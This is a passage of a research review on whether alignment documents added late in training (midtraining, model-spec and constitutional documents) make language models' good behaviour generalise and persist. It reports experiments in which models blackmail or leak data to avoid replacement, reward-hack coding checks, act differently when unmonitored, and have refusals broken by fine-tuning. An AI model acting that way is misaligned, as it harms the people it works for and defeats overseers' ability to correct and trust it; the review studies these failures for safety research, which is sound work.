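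Rofin and colleagues use this to explain why long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues first reported the effect in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on conversations, and the one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also lost more of its general ability, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning. They did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

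Later checkpoints from a training run have seen more tokens and also have a lower learning rate, so either could explain how they differ from earlier checkpoints. Two models that Rofin and colleagues examined were trained at a constant learning rate for a long time before it decayed. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

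A direct test did not confirm that the decay was the cause. The researchers continued training SmolLM3 for 2,000 updates, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero in the second half, and sharpness was similar in both runs. They suspect that the run was too short or that their substitute training data affected the result. Decay can't be the whole explanation, though. Springer and colleagues also trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters that all finished with a learning rate of zero, and those with more pretraining were still more easily damaged by fine-tuning and by random noise in their weights.

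### Falling to zero or restarting higher

These findings suggest that alignment text in the annealing stage has a weak but fairly gentle effect on the model. The small updates should disturb existing features little, as in fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but they may also make the new disposition shallow. The very end of training may not be the best place for valuable data. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models whose learning rate fell linearly to zero best fitted the batches slightly before the final phase. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested this by inserting the same high-quality data into different tenths of a run. The data worked best where the finished model had the lowest loss on its old training batches, which can be well before the end.

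The level of the learning rate matters more than whether it is falling. In Kotha and Liang's midtraining runs, all the target data arrived during the final decay, when the rate was at most about a third of its peak. Spreading the decay over the whole run would have lowered that maximum to about 3% of the peak, and for mathematics this schedule made the target data 28 times less efficient.

If learning rate decay makes a model sharper, it could also make the finished model forget more in later fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* gives modest support for avoiding decay. In two comparisons with the best decaying schedule, models trained at a constant rate averaged 1.7 and 0.8 points lower on benchmarks before SFT, but 0.3 and 1.1 points higher after it.

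Restarting at a higher learning rate, as Olmo 3 does for midtraining, lets alignment text change the model more, but it also makes the model more likely to forget what it learned earlier. Replay can reduce this risk. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. A low rate on Spanish preserved English best when there was no replay, but with replay the models could learn Spanish at a high rate and still forget little English. Midtraining usually combines a high rate with replay and SFT usually has neither, but a developer could fine-tune with both.

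### From code and mathematics to dispositions

All the experiments in this section that compare placements or learning rates measure capabilities or prediction loss. None tests whether a model stays honest or keeps refusing harmful requests. The studies of forgetting mostly measure how fine-tuning affects general knowledge, but a developer who adds alignment documents late wants to know whether the effects of those documents will last.

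The learning rate should also affect how far the weights move when a model trains on alignment text. Lu and colleagues saw a related effect when a lower DPO learning rate preserved more refusals. The learning rate used in later training will therefore affect any retention test, whether the model learned its disposition from documents or from conversations.

The benefits that Liu and colleagues found may transfer less well to alignment documents. Midtraining on code or mathematics helped most within the same domain, while a 5% share of instruction data made almost no difference to later instruction tuning. The gains were largest when the midtraining data was much closer than web text to the fine-tuning data in the words and symbols it used. Alignment documents are ordinary prose, so this measure predicts little benefit from them. But it counts only how often each token occurs, not what a document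 teaches about an assistant's behaviour.

Safety behaviour can also be much more fragile than a capability. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 on 100 harmless instruction examples. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 85.7% in one version and 59.6% in the other, while the same training did much less damage to recently learned skills in answering science and news questions. A schedule that preserves mathematics well could still fail to preserve refusals.

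The closest evidence on dispositions comes from the very-end run by Tice and colleagues. That run restarted the learning rate and replayed text, so it resembles Kotha and Liang's fine-tuning with replay more than their midtraining. Its effects outlasted those of ordinary midtraining, so a developer may get much of the benefit of late placement by fine-tuning on documents with replay.

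## Documents before demonstrations: model spec midtraining

Example conversations show a model what to do but often not why. Several values could explain the same examples, so the model may learn one its developer did not intend. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by first training a model on synthetic documents about its model spec, a text that sets out how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tune it on conversations that follow the spec.

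### Two values from the same cheese data

In the simplest experiment, the fine-tuning conversations only express tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these tastes because they value affordable things or because they favour American things. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one attributing the tastes to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

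Each model applied its spec's value to subjects the conversations never mentioned. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations, showed the values less strongly.

Because the conversations were identical, the difference between the two models must come from the documents. Bayes' rule offers a rough analogy for how this could work. If $A$ and $B$ are two values and $D$ is the set of demonstrations, then

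$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The cheese data fits both values equally well, so the first factor on the right is 1, and the odds set by the documents don't change however many such conversations the model is trained on. Demonstrations that favour one value do change the odds. If the documents make $A$ a thousand times as likely as $B$, and each new example is ten times as likely under $B$, three examples are enough to make the odds even again. Gradient descent does not follow this rule exactly, but the analogy shows how documents could strongly affect generalisation from ambiguous data and still give little protection against contrary data.

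### The cheese experiment on six models

A model might also become more pro-American just from reading pro-American documents, whatever the fine-tuning data says. To separate this from a real effect on how the model interprets the cheese data, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

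where each $T$ is the strength of the value after the training named. If a model chose the affordable option 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the cheese data, 60% with the documents and 65% with both, $I$ would be zero. The two effects would simply add up. A positive $I$ means that the combination does more than that.

Of the twelve results (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the model family used in the original experiment, $I$ was 0.16 for pro-American values but slightly negative for affordability. Baines and colleagues describe the effects as small and inconsistent. They did only one training run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring.

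$I$ can be positive even when the cheese data didn't bring out the intended value. In OLMo, $I$ was 0.09 for pro-American values, yet the model trained on pro-American documents was less pro-American with the cheese data than without it. $I$ was positive only because the cheese data lowered the score even more in the model trained without those documents. The original experiment shows that documents can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous examples, but this doesn't happen reliably across models.

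### Email agents facing replacement

A more realistic experiment tested agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. The model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

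The models were first trained on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec, then fine-tuned on single-turn conversations that follow it. These conversations involve no tools or emails, so the test is very different from the fine-tuning data. The main comparison is with models that were not trained on the documents but were fine-tuned on conversations that include written reasoning. The table shows how often the models took a misaligned action, with the original figures first and those from Baines and colleagues' re-evaluation of the released models in brackets.

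| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% (67%) | 54% (51%) |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% (48%) | 14% (14%) |
| Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% (3%) | 7% (11%) |

Li and colleagues report that the two stages combined did much better than either alone. In both models, training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning also did better than training only on conversations with reasoning. This matters to developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning, since training directly on that reasoning may make it less informative.

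Training on the documents first has a large, repeatable advantage in Qwen2.5. When Baines and colleagues did the training themselves, misalignment was 44% with conversations alone and 6% with the documents first. In Qwen3, the conversations produced most of the improvement, and in the re-evaluation the documents lowered the misalignment rate by only about three more percentage points.

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, give a further reason for caution about Qwen3. They measured the released models on two scenarios, one about leaking data and one that could lead to an employee's death. The documents reduced average misalignment from 12.3% to 4.3%. Leaks fell from 20% to zero, but lethal actions rose from 4.7% to 8.7%. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning stage themselves, without any documents, the model almost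 never leaked data and its average was only 2% to 3%. The documents' apparent advantage in Qwen3 may therefore owe something to a peculiarity of the released comparison model.

### Midtraining after post-training

The cheese experiment started from base models, so its documents came before any post-training. The agentic experiment started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B, which had already learned to act as assistants. Despite the name "midtraining", it fine-tuned these models on documents, and it trained only small adapters.

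The largest benefit in the study therefore can't come from placing documents before post-training. It could come from the documents' content or format, from the additional training, or from putting the documents before the demonstrations. A developer who starts with a finished model can still use all of these.

Starting from a base model may still have practical advantages. Google DeepMind researchers adapting the method to Gemini 3 Flash spent weeks without a positive result and often saw severe losses of capability. They suspect that switching from a post-trained to a pretrained starting point helped, because the documents could no longer erase chat skills the model had already learned. But they also changed several other things, including how they generated and criticised the documents, and did not test each change separately.

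In the final Gemini experiments, fine-tuning on conversations improved behaviour in all four safety tests, which ranged from agentic misalignment to a simulated therapy patient with delusions. Training on the documents improved behaviour in most of the tests, often adding to the gains from conversations. Early versions of the documents had taught the model to name the desired traits, but not to show them reliably in conversation.

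### How many conversations the documents replace

Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed. Models that were first trained on the documents did better at every dataset size. To match them without the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many conversations. Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many without written reasoning and about 10 times as many with it.

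These ratios leave out the documents. If each conversation has 500 tokens, 80,000 conversations contain 40 million tokens, about as many as the documents. The documents greatly reduce the need for demonstrations, but they reduce the total training text much less.

With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 trained without documents matched the version trained with them, and both approached zero misalignment. Since both models rarely failed the test, a harder one might still show a difference. This limited result suggests that documents let a model learn a disposition from fewer conversations, but that fine-tuning alone can also teach it. These runs used one training seed each.

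### Explanations in specs and in conversations

The content of the spec also mattered. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into detailed subrules and was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training text, and adding either the explanations or the subrules reduced misalignment.

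Explanations worked better than subrules at keeping models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The position, format and quantity of the training data were the same in each comparison, so these differences come from its content.

Conversations can provide explanations too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic reduced similar misbehaviour in its Claude models. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces a temptation much like those in the test and doesn't give in. The misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values and ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

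Conversations even less similar to the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, worked better still. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misalignment as much as 85 million tokens of transcripts modelled on the test. The agentic test differs from the advice conversations in both subject and format, so fine-tuning can generalise widely without any documents.

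De la Fuente and Conmy found the same effect with a trivial behaviour. They fine-tuned a small model on mathematics answers with the final result in a box, and the model then boxed only 10% of its answers to other kinds of question. The rate rose to 95% when every training answer began with a sentence stating that the assistant always boxes its final answer. A sentence that didn't mention boxes still raised the rate to 63%, so some of the improvement came from something other than the stated reason, which the researchers can't explain.

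### Anthropic's constitutional documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent of a model spec, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Anthropic calls this method synthetic document fine-tuning, but the documents came before post-training. The researchers trained a base model on the documents, then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of chat transcripts. The comparison model had only the chat stage. Since the documents were added at the end of pretraining, as continued pretraining, this experiment is a better test of late documents than the Qwen experiments. But it has no comparison model trained on the same material at a later stage.

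The documents included imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and none described blackmail or the other test scenarios. The blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary but difficult conversations, reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers believe it helped that the stories could describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions. They are unsure whether any collection of stories about kind AI systems would have worked as well.

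One experiment by Kutasov and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of format. For each set of documents, they had Claude turn the documents into conversations, each with a user question and a lightly rephrased document as the answer. They then trained separate models on the documents and on the conversations. Training on documents was clearly better at teaching the model the facts of the constitution and at preventing it from inventing parts of it. It was only slightly better on open-ended questions about values, which are closer to a test of behaviour.

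The proposed explanation is that a model learns most of its knowledge from documents, so it readily absorbs new facts in that form. Conversations might instead teach it that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about the subject. This advantage concerns knowledge, and the comparison did not include the blackmail test, so it gives little reason to think the large fall in blackmail depended on the document format.

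### Rules that no demonstration covers

Documents should be most useful where a developer has no demonstrations. Baines and colleagues tested this with the fairness charter for AI dispatchers described earlier. The documents covered all seven of the charter's rules for choosing a crew, but the fine-tuning examples involved only five. After fine-tuning, models followed those five almost perfectly with or without the documents.

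On the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Late documents can therefore teach behaviour that the demonstrations leave out, though not reliably. The gain was smaller without worked examples of these rules, as it was in the test of the whole charter.

### What later training removes

de la Fuente and Conmy tested retention directly on the released Qwen3 models. They continued to fine-tune both on general instructions, using answers that Qwen3 had written itself. The learning rate was 10⁻⁴, the same as in their own runs of the alignment stage. Misalignment rose in both models. At the worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement over the untreated model, compared with 39% for the model that had trained on the documents first.

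This is the most direct evidence so far that training on documents can make alignment last longer than training on conversations alone. However, it comes from a single run, and the comparison didn't control for the amount of data, since the document-trained model trained on 41 million more tokens about the same spec. The documents also came after Qwen3's original post-training, so even a reliable result would not be evidence for placing alignment data at the end of pretraining.

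The behaviour also survived later training better when the researchers mixed Qwen3's own answers to ordinary instructions into the alignment fine-tuning data from the start than when they fine-tuned on alignment conversations alone. This mixing is a form of replay and requires no documents.

Anthropic tested whether the effects of training on constitutional documents persist through reinforcement learning. It gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on such documents. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that were more aligned at the start stayed more aligned throughout. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it supported what the documents had taught. None of the four versions was taught the constitution's content through conversations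 alone, so the result doesn't show that the effects of documents last longer than those of conversations.

The documents had much less influence when Baines and colleagues repeated their test with ambiguous crew assignments on a Gemma model, using reinforcement learning instead of SFT. The reward didn't distinguish between following the charter and minimizing cost. When the two later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter only about 8 points more often than a control, and both usually chose the cheapest crew. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

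Contrary examples also weakened the effect in the email test. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers, about 200, with ones that contradicted the spec. In Qwen2.5, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents still helped, but misalignment rose about as much with them as without them. With 20% contrary answers, the model trained on documents was as misaligned as the original model. Li and colleagues had found more resistance to contrary data, but the runs in that experiment started at about 50% misalignment, which left little room for the rate to rise.

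Fine-tuning can also weaken what a model learned from documents, even when the fine-tuning data doesn't contradict them. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues used documents to teach models a fictional programming language, then fine-tuned them to use it on programs that followed only half of its unusual rules. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other rules in 75% of the questions that called for them. That fell to 68% after fine-tuning on 256 examples, and to 50% in a separate run with 1,024 examples.

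The evidence for better generalisation is stronger than the evidence for better retention. Documents can influence what a model learns from demonstrations and partly fill the gaps between them, although conversations that give reasons can have some of the same effect. Whether this influence lasts seems to depend heavily on what the model trains on next. Even the favourable retention result comes from documents added to a finished assistant. None of these experiments compares how well the same content survives the same later training when it is presented as documents before post-training and as conversations during it.

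## Late alignment data in larger models: two tests with different outcomes

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, or only light training after the documents. In 2026, two groups tested late alignment documents in more capable models. OpenAI found that the effect faded as the tests became less like the documents. Desiree Cho and colleagues found that the documents reduced blackmail, and that the reduction lasted through all the further training they tried.

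### Three versions of a reasoning model

OpenAI started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems take the aligned action, and another on the same amount of text in which they take the misaligned action. Both sets came from the midtraining data that Tice and colleagues published. A third copy skipped this stage.

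OpenAI calls the method alignment midtraining but describes the step as fine-tuning a pretrained model, and OpenAI mixed in no ordinary text. The closest match in the placement study is the very-end run, although half of that run's tokens were replayed data.

All three copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. The three finished models did about equally well on difficult science questions and competitive programming, so training on nothing but alignment documents did no lasting damage to these abilities.

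The aligned and misaligned documents had the same formats, quantity and position in training, so a consistent difference between the two models trained on them would have to come from what the AI systems in the documents did.

### From multiple-choice questions to agents

OpenAI used three groups of tests, each less similar to the documents than the one before. The models reasoned before every answer or action.

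| Tests | Aligned against misaligned documents | Either set against no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from the placement study | Aligned documents better | Aligned documents better, misaligned documents worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, one test in favour of each on the other two | Equal or better with either set |
| Agent tests | Mixed, with no significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

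The three models ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions. All three gave aligned answers more often than the smaller models in the placement study did, and they differed less from one another. The differences were smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. OpenAI writes in its introduction that the effects of the misaligned documents tend to disappear after reasoning post-training, but in its detailed results it still reports a clear difference on these questions.

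The chat tests were more varied. In one, the model wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception, with names and other identifying details removed. Others measured compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, willingness to remove safety checks, and blackmail by a model facing replacement. The aligned documents gave better results than the misaligned ones only on blackmail. The misaligned documents gave better results on a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health, economics and law.

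In the agent tests, the models could secretly break rules, underperform on purpose, or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The model with aligned documents behaved best in tests of colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, but worst in a test that involved checking a long document. With this many tests, some differences in each direction would appear by chance.

### Why misaligned documents might help

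Both sets of documents gave substantially better results than no documents on the benchmark of difficult trade-offs and on blackmail. If the documents worked by showing the model what character an AI system has, the misaligned set should have made these scores worse.

OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient, so that the model picks up good tendencies from fewer examples during reinforcement learning. The documents would help the model notice that a situation has a moral side, and later training would determine how it responds. One of the published misaligned documents fits this idea. In it, a news feature describes an AI monitor's silence about a security flaw as a problem for future safety design. A model could learn from this both that AI systems behave this way and that the behaviour is a failure.

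The hypothesis has a gap. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and included no safety training from which a model could obviously learn good tendencies. But scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during this stage. OpenAI does not explain the improvement, and concludes in its summary that additional reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents.

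Two other explanations remain possible. Documents about AI safety may help a model recognise that it is being tested, a possibility OpenAI itself raises. The untreated model also missed 340 million tokens of training, so some of its disadvantage could come from training on less text. A fourth copy, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, would have settled whether it did.

OpenAI presents the results as early and negative, and suggests that using more than 340 million tokens, teaching the model its own spec, or inserting the documents earlier might work better. It chose a late stage because developers can try adding one with less risk than changing pretraining. None of its models received the documents earlier, so the idea that the effects of earlier documents would better survive reinforcement learning is a conjecture.

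### A constitution in midtraining

In July 2026, Cho and colleagues published a test of what they call constitutional midtraining. The University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety* describes the test for general readers. The researchers used Nemotron 3 Super, an open 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA, and wrote training documents about 40 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For midtraining, they mixed these documents evenly with high-quality pretraining text. They trained a control model on the pretraining text alone.

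Half of the treated conditions used documents that contained an explicit block of reasoning about what to do, and the other half used the same documents with that block removed. The version with the reasoning contains 258 million tokens, and the version without it contains 137 million. The researchers give the size of their corpus as 394 million tokens, which counts both versions, but each treated model appears to have seen only one.

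The other variation was the order of the values. The researchers turned the description of each value into a vector $e_i$ with a language model and calculated how central it was:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{39}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A value scores high if its description resembles those of the other 39. The researchers grouped the values into four clusters. In half of the treated conditions they trained on the most central cluster first, and in the other half they mixed all the values throughout.

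They tested every model after midtraining, after SFT, and after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table compares the average of the four treated conditions with the control.

| Test | After midtraining | After SFT | After school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the constitution's values | Better | Better | Better |
| Other AI safety questions | Better | Better | Better |
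| Blackmail | 18.5 points lower | 18.7 points lower | 17.5 points lower |
| Behaving the same when unmonitored | Better | No lasting gain | No lasting gain |
| Holding a position under pressure for two turns | Better | No lasting gain | No lasting gain |
| Resolving conflicts between values | Better | No lasting gain | No lasting gain |

The treated models did no worse than the control on tests of general knowledge, common sense and mathematics.

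### How much the blackmail result proves

Measured in percentage points, the models kept about 95% of the reduction in blackmail to the end of training. They kept slightly less of the relative reduction, because SFT made every model blackmail more often. To use invented figures, if the control's rate rose from 40% to 60% while the gap stayed at 18 points, the documents would have prevented 45% of the blackmail before SFT but only 30% after it.

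The later training was also mild. GSM8K did the least damage of the three benign tasks Qi and colleagues tested. Cho and colleagues write that their post-training was orders of magnitude smaller than the largest open-source runs. It included no preference optimisation, and they make no claim about durability at production scale.

All four treated conditions share a single control, so anything unusual about that control would affect all four comparisons. But other developers have also seen reductions in blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found a large one after training on constitutional documents, and OpenAI's model trained on aligned documents blackmailed less than its untreated model.

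Cho and colleagues propose that the gains lasted for default behaviour that a model can state as a rule, and disappeared on tests that required the model to resist something in the conversation. Distance from the training text can't fully explain the difference, because the test of unmonitored behaviour reused the questions about the constitution's values and changed only the system prompt. After SFT, the documents still improved the models' answers to those questions, but no longer made the answers more consistent between monitored and unmonitored settings.

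Training on conversations may prepare a model better for this kind of pressure. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, SFT on single-turn conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash even in a five-turn test where an auditor model kept adapting its tactics to make Gemini break its principles. That training taught the desired behaviour directly, whereas the SFT data used by Cho and colleagues did not contain the constitution's content.

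### Why order made no difference

Neither the order of the values nor the reasoning blocks had a consistent lasting effect. Cho and colleagues conclude that including constitutional content matters more than how it is structured, though they are cautious about the result on order.

The test of order was weak. Average centrality ran only from 0.632 in the most central cluster (broad safety, ethics and avoiding harm) to 0.578 in the least central (honesty and related values), so the clusters hardly differ on the measure that determined their order. The result is also little evidence on whether alignment data should come late, because every treated model trained on all the values during one short stage, and only the sequence within that stage changed. Lu and colleagues, who found a large effect of order, moved safety text before or after 500 million tokens of ordinary web text.

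The reasoning blocks had one unwelcome effect immediately after midtraining. They made models more likely to choose the compliant option over the more ethical one when values conflicted. The blocks also nearly doubled the amount of text but brought no lasting benefit, which is some evidence that the amount of text was not what limited the result.

### What could explain the difference

| | OpenAI | Cho and colleagues |
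|---|---|---|
| Alignment text per model | 340 million tokens | 137 or 258 million tokens |
| Content | AI systems making aligned or misaligned choices | Values from a constitution, applied in many settings |
| Ordinary text in the same stage | None | Evenly mixed in |
| Untreated comparison | Skipped the stage | Trained on ordinary text only |
| Later training | SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning | SFT, then school mathematics |

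The models' ability is an unlikely explanation. Geodesic Research, the AI safety organisation where Tice and O'Brien work, describes Nemotron 3 Super as roughly as capable as o4-mini.

Mixing in ordinary text could have made the constitutional documents more effective, since replay often helps a model learn new material better. But OpenAI's model clearly learned something from its unmixed documents, because its answers to multiple-choice questions still showed an effect after reinforcement learning. A lack of ordinary text also wouldn't explain why aligned and misaligned documents had such similar effects in chat.

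The type of document is a more plausible explanation for the different outcomes. A story about an AI monitor that reports a flaw teaches one decision, whereas a document about a constitution can state the general principle and the reason for it. In the work on model spec midtraining, explanations made models less likely to reinterpret rules. However, Cho and colleagues did not train a model on any other kind of alignment document, so they can't show that documents about the constitution worked better than stories would have.

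The amount of later training probably matters more. OpenAI's models went through reinforcement learning that improved nearly all their chat scores, with or without the documents, so the documents had less to add. Blackmail was the exception, and the documents still made a substantial difference there. In the other study, SFT made blackmail worse, and the documents' advantage also lasted. Late documents may therefore most visibly affect behaviour that post-training fails to improve.

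The two studies' results look more different than they are because the studies used different comparisons. After a realistic reasoning pipeline, OpenAI's model trained on aligned documents behaved as well as or better than the untreated model on all seven chat tests. If OpenAI had trained only those two models, it might have reported a success. The result looks negative because a model trained on misaligned documents did about as well. Cho and colleagues did not test misaligned documents. Their control model was trained on no additional text about AI, so greater salience could also explain their gains, as they acknowledge.

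Neither study used SFT to train a model on the same content. Cho and colleagues list this among their limitations and say that the gains might be possible without midtraining. They offer three reasons why the effects of midtraining might last longer: the model may still be more adaptable at that stage, midtraining may organise the model's existing knowledge, and next-token training may store the content as knowledge about the world. Their experiment can't separate these explanations from one another, or from the effect of training on the content at any stage.

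A funding proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek money for projects, describes a comparison that could separate the effect of timing from the effects of format and training method. The applicants would convert the documents from model spec midtraining into example conversations, preference pairs and reinforcement learning tasks. They would then insert each version, and the original documents, at five points in the pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using four random seeds for each. At the last point, every version would come after pretraining, so only the format and training method would differ. A larger follow-up would test whether the best methods still work after full post-training. The project would cost about $773,000, nearly all of it for computing.

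### Reinforcement learning that rewards the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, and the runs that followed training on Anthropic's constitutional documents rewarded harmlessness. Flawed rewards that favour misconduct are a more serious danger. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages it. Geodesic Research thinks long reinforcement learning for capabilities may be the most important source of misalignment, and says that nobody has seriously tested how well an initially aligned model resists it. It plans such tests on Nemotron 3 Super. Several smaller experiments suggest what to expect, although their reinforcement learning lasted at most a few hundred steps.

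In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a constitution with five rules. They used synthetic documents, SFT and reinforcement learning, which is far more alignment training than documents alone. They then rewarded both the original model and the models with the constitution for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% within 60 steps. The models with the constitution reached 60% at that point and caught up with the original by step 120.

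The rate still reached 65% when the researchers continued to reward following the constitution on other prompts. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay did not depend on that rule and may have come from the additional training in general.

The constitution did change how the models justified harmful answers. Before 92% of these answers, they reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. One model decided that an improvised knife was too small a weapon to fall under its rules.

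In a further experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models in coding environments that allowed reward hacking, where a model earns the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat on programming tasks, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. They did keep some advantages over the original model. They cheated less on short writing tasks unlike the training environments, and their lying rose only slightly after the training on harmful requests, while the original model's rose more.

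Explaining the rules made little difference here, unlike in the work on model spec midtraining. But the explanation the researchers tested derived every rule from American interests, which are an odd reason to be honest or avoid harm. The researchers also trained gpt-oss-20b on the documents after its original post-training, so the experiment tests how well taught values persist under opposing rewards. It doesn't test the effect of placing the documents before post-training.

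### Changing what reinforcement learning teaches

Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks, a form of reward hacking, sometimes become misaligned in unrelated situations. A developer who can't prevent the cheating might still limit this effect. One known remedy is to tell the model in its prompt during reinforcement learning that cheating is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't come to see itself as a bad actor. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training on documents beforehand could serve the same purpose. They took Llama 3.3 70B after its normal post-training, trained it on about 200 million tokens of documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, and then rewarded it for cheating.

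The documents led the model to defend reward hacking, even in debates, and to approve of its own cheating. But they also made the spread of misalignment worse. After reinforcement learning, the combined misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. The prompt, by contrast, prevented the spread of misalignment in the original model.

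Jose and Stastny did steer the outcome with other documents, which linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. A model trained on these texts adopted that style of moral reasoning once it had learned to cheat. They conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override one from pretraining. That would limit late alignment data, which often has to compete with what a model has already read about AI systems. The documents may have had less effect than they would in a full midtraining stage, because Jose and Stastny trained only adapters and used a learning rate ten times lower than in the reinforcement learning that followed.

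The method of later training affects how much difference the documents make, even when that training doesn't reward bad behavior. In the crew assignment test by Baines and colleagues, the charter documents made a difference of 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, but 34 points after SFT on the same task. SFT shows the model an answer to imitate, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever strategy already earns the reward, and choosing the cheapest crew earned it every time. When the model reasoned before answering, the documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning, and that effect shrank only slightly over 256 steps.

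O'Brien and colleagues report the best result for late documents under harmful rewards, using the same 120-billion-parameter base model as Cho and colleagues. Their documents described AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a new token. The researchers midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of replayed text, then put it through ordinary SFT. Next, they rewarded it for dangerous advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the special mode, and tested it without that prompt.

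Without any intervention, misalignment rose almost to its maximum, both on requests for advice and in other situations. With documents that covered several kinds of misconduct, it stayed near its minimum in every run. A training prompt that told the model to give harmful advice, used without special documents, failed in at least one run. The result depended on the documents' content, and making good behaviour more salient was evidently not enough. Documents about an AI system that behaves equally well inside and outside the mode did not reliably contain the misalignment, nor did documents about a mode in which it turns every conversation to baking.

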